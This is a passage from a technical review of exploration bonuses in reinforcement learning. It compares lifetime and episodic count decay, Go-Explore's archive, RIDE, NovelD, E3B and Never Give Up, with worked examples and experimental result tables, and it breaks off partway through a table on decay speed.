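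But such an agent may never find the truly best policy. Kolter and Ng prove that for any bonus that falls faster than 1/√n, there is some task in which the agent has more than a 15% chance of staying clearly below the optimum for an unlimited number of steps. In their example, the agent chooses between a slot machine with a known, fixed payout and one with random payouts that are slightly better on average. If the random machine does badly in the first few tries, a bonus that shrinks too fast will be too small to make the agent try it again. So the slow decay that prolongs the loop in the chain also keeps the agent from giving up on an option too early.

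Adding up a bonus for every step can overstate how much the agent has left to learn. *Count Counts* (2025), which applies count-based bonuses to language models that learn to reason, makes this point about paths of H steps. If each step has an independent uncertainty of 1, the uncertainty about the whole path is √H, but a bonus of 1 per step adds up to H. For a path of 100 steps, the bonuses total 100, while the uncertainty is 10. The agent becomes too optimistic about long paths and explores them too much. *Count Counts* therefore calculates a single bonus from the accumulated uncertainty, filters it, and scales it so that it does not overpower the reward for a correct answer.

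### Detachment and the archive in Go-Explore

Because lifetime decay never restores a bonus, an agent can use up the rewards that lead to an unexplored area. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call this problem detachment and describe intrinsic reward as "a consumable resource". In their example, the agent starts each episode between two mazes:

1. It happens to enter the western maze, and the bonuses lead it through about half of the maze.
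2. A random change in behaviour then takes it into the eastern maze, where everything is new, and it explores that maze completely.
3. The unexplored half of the western maze would still pay a high bonus, but the path to it is familiar and pays almost nothing.
4. The agent has also forgotten how to get there, because training on the eastern maze has overwritten what its neural network had learned about the western one.

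This example depends on forgetting. An agent with an exact table of values would go back to reach a new state 26 steps away, because at γ = 0.99 a bonus of 1 there would still be worth 0.78 at the start. Strehl and Littman's agent keeps such a table, so its guarantee does not rule out detachment in agents that use neural networks.

A store of past experience could prevent the forgetting, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that it would have to be very large, which can make training unstable. Slowly adding the bonuses back would not reliably solve the problem either, because the agent could explore the two mazes in the same order and forget the western one again.

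Go-Explore instead keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached and how it got there. To keep the archive manageable, it groups similar states into cells. On Atari, it shrinks each screen to 11 × 8 grey pixels with a few levels of brightness, and screens that then look identical belong to the same cell. The exploration phase repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, usually favouring cells that it has seldom visited or that recently led to new ones.
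2. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way, for example by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. It explores from there, for example with random actions.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces the stored route to a known cell if it has found a better one.

Visit counts can still affect which cell the program picks, but no cell's probability of being picked falls to zero. The agent also does not need bonuses along the way to get back to a distant cell.

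Returning to a state without exploring along the way also addresses what Ecoffet and colleagues call derailment. Ordinary agents take random actions throughout an episode, and on a long, precise route even a few of these can keep the agent from reaching the area to be explored. If a route needs 100 exact actions and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the agent completes it in about 0.6% of attempts.

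After exploration, the program trains a policy to imitate the best routes under random disturbances. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) reports an average score of 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. On Pitfall, a game with few rewards and many small penalties, the policy averaged 6,954, while earlier methods had scored nothing under the same test conditions.

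These results show that the whole method works, but not how much of the improvement came from preventing detachment. Go-Explore could also skip the journey to each cell by restoring saved game states, which most earlier methods could not do. Ecoffet and colleagues present detachment as a hypothesis about why bonus-driven agents fail.

In their closest comparison with a count bonus, Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the bonus's failure to derailment instead. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on one of four shelves and received a task reward only for succeeding. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four. An agent with a count bonus based on the same cells found no task reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration. It never learned to grasp the object reliably, which put many cells out of reach.

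Restoring saved states requires a simulator, so a robot in the real world can't do it. The 2021 paper therefore also tests a version that trains a policy to travel to chosen cells. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes later methods that also choose explicit goals at the edge of the known area. One of them, Latent Exploration Along the Frontier, learns which states are within reach, goes to the edge of that region, and only then explores at random.

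### When the bonus runs out before the goal

An agent can also lose its incentive to explore without forgetting anything. Suppose it can reach only 100 positions until it performs a rare sequence of actions that opens a door. After a million steps spread evenly over these positions, each one gives a bonus of only 0.01. If the agent counts only visits to positions, the count does not distinguish actions that might open the door from actions it has tried thousands of times, so the search depends on chance.

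Counting each action separately, as Strehl and Littman do, would help if a single untried action opened the door. If opening it took a sequence of actions, the state would also have to record the agent's progress. Otherwise every step might look familiar, even if the agent had never performed the steps in the right order.

Some familiar places remain useful because they lead to new ones. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reader who finishes a novel and goes back to the bookshop for another. The reader doesn't want to read the same book again, but values the shop more than before. A count bonus would shrink for both. A planning agent could still value the shop because it expects to find new books there, but an agent that has not learned this connection loses its reason to return.

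### The alarm environment

A count bonus can reward uninformative behaviour even as the bonus shrinks. Viteri and colleagues show this in their alarm environment, where the agent first chooses between inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and play, which keeps the random display on. The alarm rings at most once, and in both modes the agent can observe the alarm on every second step.

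Each observation is one of four labels, from 0 to 3. In inspection mode, every observation is 0 except for at most two, the answer at the start and the single ring. In play mode, an agent that keeps pressing the same button sees the display switch at random between 2 and 3, with 0s in between from the silent alarm. The bonus for an observation is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times that label has appeared before.

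All the labels become familiar, and their bonuses shrink as intended. But spreading observations over several labels earns more than repeating one, because each count then grows more slowly. Over 100 steps, inspection earns at most about 20, while playing with one button earns about 30.

Viteri and colleagues prove that over H steps, inspection earns a total bonus of at most 2√H + 2, while one-button play earns at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. At H = 64, these bounds are 18 and about 18.3, and the gap widens as H grows. Every policy that maximises the count bonus therefore skips inspection when the horizon is 64 steps or more. The true crossover may come earlier, since the proof shows only that 64 steps are enough.

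An inspecting agent loses no information by giving up the display, because it could generate equivalent random labels itself. An agent that has skipped inspection cannot tell whether the alarm will ever ring, however long it has been silent.

The proof concerns an agent that pursues the bonus alone. A large enough task reward for knowing the answer could make inspection the better choice. The preference for play also depends on a finite horizon. With no limit on the number of steps, both modes earn an infinite total and an average of zero per step, so an agent maximising either measure has no reason to prefer one mode to the other.

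## Episodic decay: resetting the count at the start of each episode

Under episodic decay, every state's bonus returns to its full size at the start of each episode. The agent therefore keeps its incentive to follow a familiar route to a distant, unexplored area, which removes one cause of detachment. The drawback is that the bonus never fades over training.

The two main forms are the first-visit bonus and a bonus of β/√N, where N now counts only the visits in the current episode.

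### How long the agent in the chain keeps looping

Suppose the original bonuses in the six-state chain become first-visit bonuses and the starting state counts as visited. The agent earns 1 for entering S2 and 1 for entering S3. It can then earn nothing more in S1 to S3 during the episode, so looping is worth 0 and leaving is worth 11γ². Leaving is therefore better at every γ above zero, including the high values at which a fixed bonus made looping the best choice.

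The 1/√N form is much weaker. At γ = 0.99, the agent gains by making about 86 visits to each of the three states, as it does with a lifetime count, but now it does so again in every episode that is long enough:

| Bonus in the chain at γ = 0.99 | Steps of looping in the first long episode | Steps of looping in each later one |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no limit | no limit |
| 1/√N, lifetime count | about 260 | almost none |
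| 1/√N, episodic count | about 260 | about 260 |
| 1/N, episodic count | about 27 | about 27 |
| First visit only | 0 | 0 |

Over 1,000 long episodes, the agent spends about 260,000 steps looping with the episodic 1/√N bonus and 260 with the lifetime version. At γ = 0.999, the agent would visit each state about 8,300 times in every episode. At γ = 0.9, even a second visit would not be worth the delay.

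In shorter episodes, an agent that cannot tell how much time is left may never leave the loop. In a 100-step episode, looping throughout earns about 30 under the 1/√N rule, compared with 13 for going straight to S6. Under the first-visit rule, looping throughout earns only 2.

The forms also differ for an agent that has never entered S6. Under the 1/√N rule, looping remains the best option it has found, so an ε-greedy agent still needs about 16,000 steps on average to cross the gap. Under the first-visit rule, once an agent that keeps track of its visits has entered S3, it has no reason to prefer left or right. If it breaks ties at random, it then reaches S6 in about 24 steps on average. If all six states give a first-visit bonus, the state to the right is always new, and the agent can reach S6 in five steps.

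### RIDE, NovelD and E3B

Researchers first added episodic counts to other bonuses as a safeguard. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward the agent for changing its surroundings:

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖/√N(s′)

Here φ(s) is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents the current state, s′ is the next state, and N is the episodic count. The numerator is the distance between the two states' representations. This distance need not shrink with training, because opening a door changes the scene no matter how often the agent has done it. On one test map, the average bonus was 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. Without the count, an agent might collect this bonus repeatedly by opening and closing the same door. Raileanu and Rocktäschel added the count to stop agents from going back and forth between very different states.

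NovelD applies the stricter first-visit rule. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, an earlier version of the method, give the agent a bonus for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory:

max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0), if this is the first visit to s′ in the episode

In this formula, N is a lifetime count, which the program approximates with the RND error. If the agent has visited s 100 times and s′ only 4 times, crossing from s to s′ earns 0.24. Going back earns nothing but is not penalized, because the formula replaces negative values with zero. Without the first-visit condition, the agent could cross repeatedly and earn nearly 0.24 each time until the count for s′ had grown. Zhang and colleagues say they added the condition to prevent this back-and-forth movement.

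Both methods depend on detecting repeated states. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) show in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* how easily this fails in MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. The screen includes a clock, so every observation is new, the episodic count is always 1, and NovelD performs poorly. Counting only the agent's position solved a task with several rooms but failed on one that required using an object. Counting only the game's text messages had the opposite result.

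Their own method, E3B, replaces the count with a measure of how much the current state differs from earlier ones in the episode:

b = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over earlier states in the episode

The matrix C records which directions in representation space the agent has already covered, and λ is a small constant that makes C invertible. For example, if each representation has two numbers and λ = 1, then after nine visits to the state (1, 0), another visit earns 0.1, while a visit to (0, 1) earns 1. The state (0.7, 0.7), which lies between them, earns 0.54. If every state has its own separate direction, the bonus is 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of earlier visits. With λ = 1, this is exactly 1/N, which would keep an agent looping in the chain for about 27 steps per episode.

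E3B, like ICM, learns φ by predicting the agent's actions, so φ is unlikely to encode a clock. On 16 MiniHack tasks, E3B did better overall than the other methods, and a version that never reset C did significantly worse.

### Adding the count to four other bonuses

The same 2022 paper reports that RIDE, NovelD and a third method, AGAC, failed to learn on a MiniGrid task without the episodic term. AGAC rewards an agent for acting differently from a second policy that imitates it, and adds an episodic 1/√N bonus. On this evidence, the episodic term was essential to all three methods, although their designers had presented it as a detail.

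Andres and colleagues found a less drastic effect. On the five MiniGrid tasks they also used to compare decay schedules, they tested four bonuses alone, divided by √N with an episodic count, and restricted to first visits. The table gives the millions of training steps until agents reached the best possible average return, over three runs:

| Bonus and episodic rule | 7 small rooms | 10 small rooms | 7 large rooms | Key corridor | Maze with boxes |
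|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime counts, none | 0.93 | 1.87 | >30 | >30 | >50 |
| Lifetime counts, 1/√N | 0.76 | 1.55 | 2.77 | 3.99 | 33.17 |
| Lifetime counts, first visit | 0.85 | >20 | 1.64 | 1.97 | 45.26 |
| RND, none | 3.83 | 7.84 | >30 | 10.83 | >50 |
| RND, 1/√N | 1.41 | 1.72 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 18.54 |
| RND, first visit | 1.18 | 1.36 | 1.97 | 4.78 | 21.19 |
| RIDE, none | 4.71 | 5.29 | >30 | 11.44 | 39.68 |
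| RIDE, 1/√N | 2.49 | 2.27 | 4.00 | 6.63 | 30.88 |
| RIDE, first visit | 3.17 | 3.27 | 1.95 | 5.13 | 32.14 |
| ICM, none | 2.67 | >20 | >30 | 8.02 | 34.04 |
| ICM, 1/√N | 3.25 | 1.68 | >30 | 5.32 | 19.05 |
| ICM, first visit | 1.56 | 1.90 | 2.11 | 4.72 | 20.74 |

Agents with an episodic rule were almost always faster, and on seven large rooms no bonus worked without one. The decay schedules had much smaller effects on the same tasks. But RIDE without its count still solved four of the five tasks, so whether the count is essential depends on the task and perhaps on the learning algorithm, which differed between the two papers.

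Neither episodic rule was clearly better. Each was faster in ten of the 20 comparisons, although the first-visit rule reached 95% of the best return sooner in 15. In one surprising failure under the first-visit rule, agents with lifetime counts did not solve ten small rooms within 20 million steps. Henaff and colleagues (2023) note that the 1/√N form did worse than first-visit bonuses in their experiments, but give no figures.

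The chain predicts a large advantage for first-visit bonuses, but these tasks may not test that prediction. The count bonus had a weight of 0.005, so even an agent that received the full bonus on every step forever would get a discounted total of only 0.5 at γ = 0.99, while the goals were worth between 0.65 and 0.95 before discounting. The bonus was therefore seldom large enough to outweigh a goal the agent knew, and most of the improvement probably came from faster searching.

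### The agent has to remember where it has been

An episodic bonus depends on the agent's history, so an agent that sees only its current state cannot distinguish a first visit to S3 from a fiftieth. If it enters S3 fifty times in an episode and earns 1 only on the first visit, it learns that entering S3 earns 0.02 on average, which is still more than the 0 it earns in S4. An agent without a memory can therefore keep looping under a first-visit rule until it finds S6. To prevent this, designers can give the agent a memory or add the counts to its input.

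Malegaonkar and colleagues measured how much memory matters. They trained agents with five kinds of memory network, and one kind with no memory, on three tasks:

- In MysteryPath, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error. Stepping off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode.
- In MemoryS13, the agent has to look at an object near the start and choose the matching side at a distant junction. Guessing succeeds half the time.
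- In TinyReproduce, the agent sees ten symbols on a fixed schedule and has to repeat them in reverse order.

The table gives average success rates over ten runs, first without a bonus and then with E3B:

| Memory network | MysteryPath | MemoryS13 | TinyReproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% → 18% | 50% → 92% | 90% → 90% |
| LSTM | 14% → 17% | 50% → 98% | 91% → 93% |
| RetNet | 16% → 56% | 49% → 91% | 0% → 0% |
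| GatedDeltaNet | 17% → 63% | 76% → 97% | 33% → 31% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% → 34% | 86% → 76% | 1% → 1% |
| No memory | 6% → 0% | 35% → 50% | 0% → 0% |

On MysteryPath, E3B made the agents explore more of the grid, but this helped only if they could remember a long path. Agents with RetNet or GatedDeltaNet improved by 40 percentage points or more, those with GRU or LSTM improved by about 4, and those without a memory went from rarely succeeding to almost never succeeding. On MemoryS13, E3B brought most networks to a similar level. The agent has to remember only one fact there, which even the weaker networks can do once the bonus has led the agent to look at the object.

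On TinyReproduce, neither E3B nor NovelD had a substantial effect under either of the two reward schemes tested. The agent's actions don't affect which symbols it sees, so it has nothing to discover by exploring. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove that in some tasks of this kind, an agent that remembers the sequence need only choose the action with the highest immediate reward. The proof applies to an idealised version of the task, and the two reward schemes differ on one of the proof's conditions.

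In these experiments, the network that computes the bonus takes only the current observation as input, not the agent's memory. The results may therefore understate how well an episodic bonus could work if it used that memory to recognise places.

### When covering ground earns more than the task

A first-visit bonus gives the agent nothing for revisiting a state, but it still gives the agent a reason to visit every state it can. Suppose a dead-end corridor of 50 states leads off S3 in the chain, and each state gives a first-visit bonus of 1. At γ = 0.99, walking to the end of the corridor earns 39.5 in discounted bonuses. The round trip delays leaving by 100 steps, which lowers the value of leaving from 10.78 to 3.95. Taking the detour and then leaving is therefore worth 43.4, about four times as much as leaving at once, so the agent will take the detour in every episode. If episodes end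 after 60 steps, its best plan is to walk to the end of the corridor and never reach S6.

For a dead end with k new states, the detour pays if the bonus per state is greater than

(1 − γ)(1 + γᵏ)V

where V is the value of leaving at once. This is between one and two times the threshold for waiting on the spot. A first-visit bonus therefore stops loops at any weight, but designers still have to keep its weight low if they want the agent to go straight to the goal.

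This incentive persists during training. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel tracked the average bonus on a task with 12 rooms, the bonuses from counts, RND and ICM fell close to zero early in training, but RIDE's was still substantial after 100 million frames. They consider this an advantage because the agent keeps a signal to explore, but it also keeps a reason to do something other than the task.

Malegaonkar and colleagues' results suggest that this can reduce performance. In one version of MysteryPath, agents received a reward of 0.1 for each step forward along the hidden path, so they could already learn what to remember from the task reward. Adding E3B lowered the success rate from 75% to 61% with RetNet, from 44% to 31% with Mamba-2 and from 31% to 18% with GRU. NovelD did less harm and raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 67% to 82%. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference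 to E3B giving a bonus on every step, while NovelD gives one only on some first visits. With E3B, RetNet agents succeeded 55–61% of the time under all four task rewards in the study, so the bonus may have influenced what they learned more than the task reward did.

The same persistence can free an agent from a trap that another reward has created. After a tiny reward for re-entering known squares had cut success rates to 2–7%, adding E3B raised them to 55% with RetNet and 62% with GatedDeltaNet. When a small penalty had stopped agents from exploring, NovelD worked about as well as E3B with GatedDeltaNet, although NovelD's bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty per step and E3B's was 2.6 times. A bonus therefore did not have to outweigh the penalty to get the agents exploring again.

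### One map or many

Henaff and colleagues (2023) compared lifetime and episodic bonuses directly. The lifetime bonus was 1/√N, and the episodic one was a first-visit bonus. In the main task, the agent has to cross six rooms whose walls are made of lava, and touching a wall ends the episode. It earns a reward only at the goal, and without a bonus it scores close to zero. The program counted either the agent's position or the game's text messages. The average scores over five runs were:

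| Task | What the program counted | Number of maps | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rooms | position | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 | – |
| Six rooms | position | 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 | – |
| Six rooms | position | 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | – |
| Six rooms | position | 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 | – |
| Six rooms | position | new each episode | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | position | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
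| Key and locked room | messages | new each episode | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Six rooms | messages | new each episode | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The lifetime bonus works well on one fixed map because it shrinks where the agent has already been, so the agent moves on until it finds the goal. When the map changes, the same counts become misleading. If the agent has visited the top-left corner many times on earlier maps, it earns almost nothing for going there now, even if the goal is there. The episodic bonus doesn't have this problem, because the agent earns as much for exploring the thousandth map as the first.

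The corridors task shows the opposite weakness. Henaff and colleagues explain it with a case in which M corridors lead away from the start and only one has a reward at its end. An episode is just long enough to walk down one corridor. Every corridor gives the same episodic bonus in every episode, so an agent that has learned to walk down one gets no extra bonus for trying another, and its chance of having picked the right one is 1/M. With a lifetime bonus, the bonus for that corridor shrinks after each visit, so the agent eventually tries the others.

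The argument depends on the agent settling on one corridor, because an agent that kept choosing at random would eventually find the reward. Runs also varied widely around the average of 0.10 (the standard deviation was 0.68), as one would expect if some agents happened to settle on a good route and others did not. With much longer episodes, the agent could walk down every corridor in one episode, and the episodic bonus would encourage it to do so.

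Whether to reset the count each episode depends on whether what is counted has the same significance in every episode. A position can be close to the goal on one map and far from it on another. But the message that a door has opened means progress on every map, so a lifetime bonus based on messages scored 0.99 in the six rooms even though the map was always new. Henaff and colleagues describe this in terms of how much the value of a position or message varies between maps. A designer can estimate this variation for simple features, but not easily for features a neural network has learned.

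The RIDE paper reported a similar contrast in 2020 for agents trained on bonuses alone in a ten-room maze. In a fixed maze, RIDE reached the tenth room, the count-based agent and RND the ninth, and ICM the sixth. When the maze changed every episode, RIDE still explored every room, but the count-based agent got only as far as the fourth, RND the third, and ICM the second.

The pattern also appears in environments with realistic images or game screens. In Habitat, a simulator of real building interiors where each episode can take place in a different building, E3B explored well while RND and ICM explored poorly. On Montezuma's Revenge, which has a fixed map, RND did well and E3B poorly. Episodic bonuses can still work on a fixed map, however. In the 2022 paper, E3B solved both versions of a sparse-reward Doom navigation task whose map never changed.

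### Multiplying the two bonuses

The last column of the table shows what happened when Henaff and colleagues multiplied the two bonuses:

1/√N, if this is the agent's first visit in the episode, and otherwise 0

In the example with M corridors, an agent walking down a corridor visits each state for the first time that episode, so the product of the episodic and lifetime bonuses equals the lifetime bonus and the agent moves on to other corridors. If maps change and the agent starts in varied places, the lifetime count N grows at about the same rate everywhere, so the product behaves like a smaller episodic bonus. The product scored at least 0.83 in each of the four cases tested.

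The product would also solve the chain's 50-state dead end. The agent still cannot gain by looping within an episode, and the bonus for exploring the corridor shrinks from one episode to the next. At γ = 0.99, the detour stops being worthwhile after about 20 episodes, whereas a purely episodic bonus would keep it worthwhile forever. But like any lifetime bonus, the product can use up the rewards that lead to an unexplored area.

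Adding the episodic and lifetime bonuses is less effective than multiplying them. Suppose that late in training two states have lifetime bonuses of 0.02 and 0.01, and that both are new in the episode. Adding an episodic bonus of 1 gives 1.02 and 1.01, so the agent barely favors the rarer state. Multiplying by 1 leaves one bonus twice as large as the other. Henaff and colleagues combined E3B with the lifetime bonuses from RND, NovelD and AGAC on 16 MiniHack tasks. Adding any of them to E3B did not meaningfully improve on E3B alone, while multiplying E3B by the RND or NovelD bonus greatly increased the median score.

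Multiplying the two bonuses is a compromise on harder environments. E3B multiplied by RND nearly matched RND alone on Montezuma's Revenge, and in Habitat it did better than RND alone but worse than E3B alone. Some programs also divide the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep its size steady. This would cancel much of the bonus's fading over training and restore the permanent incentive to explore.

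### Never Give Up

Badia and colleagues had already multiplied the two kinds of novelty in 2020, in an agent called Never Give Up (NGU). Its intrinsic reward is

r = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

α is a measure of lifetime novelty based on RND. It equals 1 when the prediction error is average and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above that. A state with an error two standard deviations above average therefore earns three times the episodic reward.

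The episodic part approximates 1/√N. The program stores a representation of every state the agent has seen in the episode, finds the k stored states closest to the current one, and adds up their similarities:

r_episodic = 1/(√(ΣK) + 0.001), where K = 0.001/(d²/d_m² + 0.001)

The similarity K depends on the distance d between the two states, and d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. An identical state counts as one visit, and a state at distance d_m counts as about a thousandth of one.

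As with E3B, the representation comes from a network that learns to predict the agent's actions. In the maze whose walls change colour at every step, an agent with this representation learned to follow each branch to its end and then backtrack, sometimes for dozens of steps. When Badia and colleagues used random features instead, the agent did not learn to do this. It could earn a high reward by moving between two squares, since the new colours made each visit look like the first.

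Despite its lifetime factor, NGU's reward does not fade over training. The factor is never less than 1, so it can raise the episodic reward but not reduce it. The episodic reward also has a minimum, because only k stored states count toward it. With k = 10, this minimum is about 0.32. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, that would be enough to keep an agent looping forever in the six-state chain.

Badia and colleagues deal with the permanent bonus by training 32 policies in one network, with values of β from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 pursues only the task reward, and they use it to measure performance. The table gives average Atari scores over three runs of 35 billion frames each:

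| Game | No bonus | RND only | Episodic only, one policy | Both, one policy | Both, 32 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 | 3,000 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall | −3.5 | −0.5 | 15,200 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 32,500 | 19,500 | 40,600 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| Venture | 2,000 | 2,700 | 46 | 876 | 1,700 |
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.7 | −8.1 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| Beam Rider | 111,100 | 85,700 | 166,500 | 114,600 | 68,700 |

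A bonus that never fades can hurt performance on the task, as it did in Pong. With a single policy, NGU lost most points, while the same agent without a bonus played almost perfectly. Training a separate policy on the task reward recovered nearly all of the lost score. On Beam Rider, however, the 32-policy agent still scored well below the agent without a bonus. Badia and colleagues suspect that the policies interfere with one another because they share a network.

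Pitfall is an exception to the pattern in Henaff and colleagues' results. Its map is fixed, yet the episodic bonus alone did best and RND alone achieved nothing. Badia and colleagues suggest that many rooms look alike, so RND gives little reward for finding a new one, and that a timer on the screen creates false novelty. NGU was the first agent to score above zero on Pitfall without demonstrations, hand-made features or changes to the game's state. But its median score relative to humans over all 57 Atari games was lower than that of the same agent without a bonus.

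### Later combinations

*When Intrinsic Motivation Fails* (2025) tests the product of a first-visit bonus and a lifetime 1/√N bonus on pairs of agents that must use switches to open doors for each other. On some maps, the agents must pass earlier switches repeatedly to reach later ones, and the lifetime bonus for those places runs out while the agents still need to go there. On maps that required a lot of backtracking, agents with only the lifetime bonus did much worse, while agents with the product continued to do well. The experiments are preliminary and cover only a few small grid worlds.

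*ELEMENT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds the bonuses instead. Its episodic bonus rewards every state in an episode according to how varied the whole episode was, so standing still lowers the reward for all of it. Its lifetime bonus depends on how far a state is from the most similar states in a record of the agent's whole history. The method rescales both bonuses to between 0 and 1 before adding them, which should reduce the problem that Henaff and colleagues found with sums.

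With the episodic bonus alone, Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, always set off in the same direction, much like an agent that has settled on one of M corridors. With the lifetime bonus alone, it tried many directions but did not go far in any of them. With both, it travelled outwards in all directions. Giving the lifetime bonus more weight made the robot explore more directions but stay closer to the start.

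ELEMENT explored more widely than RND, NGU and two other methods in all five environments. Li and colleagues then trained the agents on task rewards. The earlier exploration helped in four environments, but on Ant, every agent that had first trained on a bonus settled into an inferior way of walking and ended up worse than an agent trained only on the task.

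## How a shrinking reward disturbs learning

ELEMENT's agents on Ant kept an inferior way of walking after the bonus that produced it was gone. All three kinds of decay carry a similar risk. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume fixed rewards, but decay makes the reward non-stationary, so the same action in the same state earns different amounts at different times. To adapt, the algorithm has to unlearn what it learned while the bonus was larger, which takes time.

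### How the stored value lags behind the bonus

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimated return Q for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

Q ← Q + η × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next state − Q)

The learning rate η is usually small, so that one unusual outcome does not change the estimate much.

Suppose that an agent in a single state can either stay, which earns a bonus, or leave, which it knows to be worth 10.78, as in the six-state chain. It has stayed for so long under a fixed bonus of 1 that, at γ = 0.99, its Q for staying has reached 100. The program now starts dividing the bonus by √N, counting from 1. With η = 0.1, each visit changes Q to

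0.999 × Q + 0.1/√N

| Visit (N) | Bonus | Stored Q for staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100.0 | 10.78 |
| 86 | 0.11 | 93.4 | 10.78 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 63.8 | 10.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 40.1 | 10.78 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 16.4 | 10.78 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 10.7 | 10.78 |

The bonus is worth waiting for only until the 86th visit, but the agent stays until about the 2,500th. The Q-value falls slowly because each new estimate is based mostly on the old one, so each update removes just 0.1% of the outdated value. At γ = 0.999, each update would remove 0.01%.

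How much this lag matters depends on how quickly the bonus falls. Under the fastest global schedule that Malomgré and Simoens tested, it would add only about 1,000 steps to the 463,000 for which looping is the better choice anyway. If the program removed the bonus all at once, the agent would keep looping for about 2,200 steps without earning anything. Under episodic decay, the bonus resets each episode, so no single value of Q fits every visit.

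Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that bonuses persist in Q, so agents may get stuck moving between neighbouring states. They instead store two values for each action, Q for the task reward and U for the bonus. The agent takes the action with the highest Q + βU, so setting β to zero immediately removes the bonus from its decisions.

Morere and Ramos tested this on a small grid where a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop them off. The bonus was 0 the first time the agent took an action in a state and −1 every time after that. Exploration stopped once the agent reached a target return. Agents that learned separate values for the bonus and the task reward reached the target after 111 episodes on average and then had an average return of 0.08. Agents that added the bonus to the task reward needed 242 episodes and then averaged −33. The penalty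 for a wrong pick-up or drop-off is 0.1, so these agents must have made over 300 such mistakes per episode. But in a related test, Morere and Ramos switched off learning at the same time as exploration. If they did so here too, the agents had no chance to unlearn the old bonuses, and the result overstates the problem for agents that keep training.

### Old bonuses in the replay buffer

Many algorithms save the agent's experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If the program saves each step's total reward, the saved bonus keeps the size it had when the agent visited the state, and the agent goes on learning from that old value long after the current bonus has shrunk.

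For example, if the buffer contains every visit to the looped state, the average saved bonus is about twice the current one. The average stays above 0.108, the level that makes waiting worthwhile, until visit 317 instead of visit 86. The agent would therefore loop too long even if it learned from the buffer instantly. A sudden change causes a much longer delay. If the buffer holds the last 100,000 steps, all with a bonus of 1, and the program then stops giving the bonus, the average stays above 0.108 until new steps have replaced about 89,000 of the old ones.

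The program can avoid training on outdated bonuses by saving the task reward separately and recomputing the bonus whenever it draws a sample. For global decay, it multiplies the saved bonus by the current β. For lifetime decay, it looks up the current count, and for RND it runs the predictor again on the saved state, which takes more computation. A simple episodic count bonus doesn't need this correction, because the third visit to a state in an episode always earns the same amount.

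Morere and Ramos use a bonus that depends on how uncertain the agent's value estimates are, so it changes as the agent learns. They recompute the bonuses after every episode and report that this speeds up learning. Recomputing corrects the rewards, but the Q values that the agent learned from the old rewards still have to fall. The agent can make several updates per step from a replay buffer, though, so with correct bonuses the Q values can adjust in fewer steps.

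### How much the speed of decay matters

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, varied the size of the bonus and its speed of decay on two tasks. One of them, DeepSea, is an N-by-N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, and each step takes it down one row and either left or right. It earns 1 for reaching the bottom right corner but loses 0.01/N for each move to the right, so the best possible return is 0.99. To get there, it has to go right on all N steps, which a random policy does about once in 1,000 episodes when N is 10 and once in a billion when N is 30.

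Schäfer and colleagues designed the other task, Hallway, so that exploring conflicts with solving it. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor. It earns 1 the first time it reaches the goal and another 1 each time it has stayed there for ten steps, but it loses 0.01 for every step it moves right or stays in place. Some versions have empty cells beyond the goal, where an agent can earn novelty bonuses but no task reward. If the goal is 10 cells away, an episode lasts 20 steps, and an agent that walks there and stays earns 1.80. Many agents learned to reach the goal but then moved back and forth between it and the cell to its left, earning only 0.85. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the small penalty for staying kept these agents from discovering the larger reward.

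The experiments varied how quickly a 1/√N bonus shrinks by changing how much each visit adds to the count N. The table shows average task returns for the standard algorithms A2C and PPO on a 10 × 10 DeepSea grid and on a Hallway with 10 cells before the goal and 10 after it. The averages cover five runs and 100 evaluations spread over training, so they also reflect how quickly the agents learned.

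| Added to N per visit | DeepSea, A2C | DeepSea, PPO | Hallway, A2C | Hallway, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (slowest decay) | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
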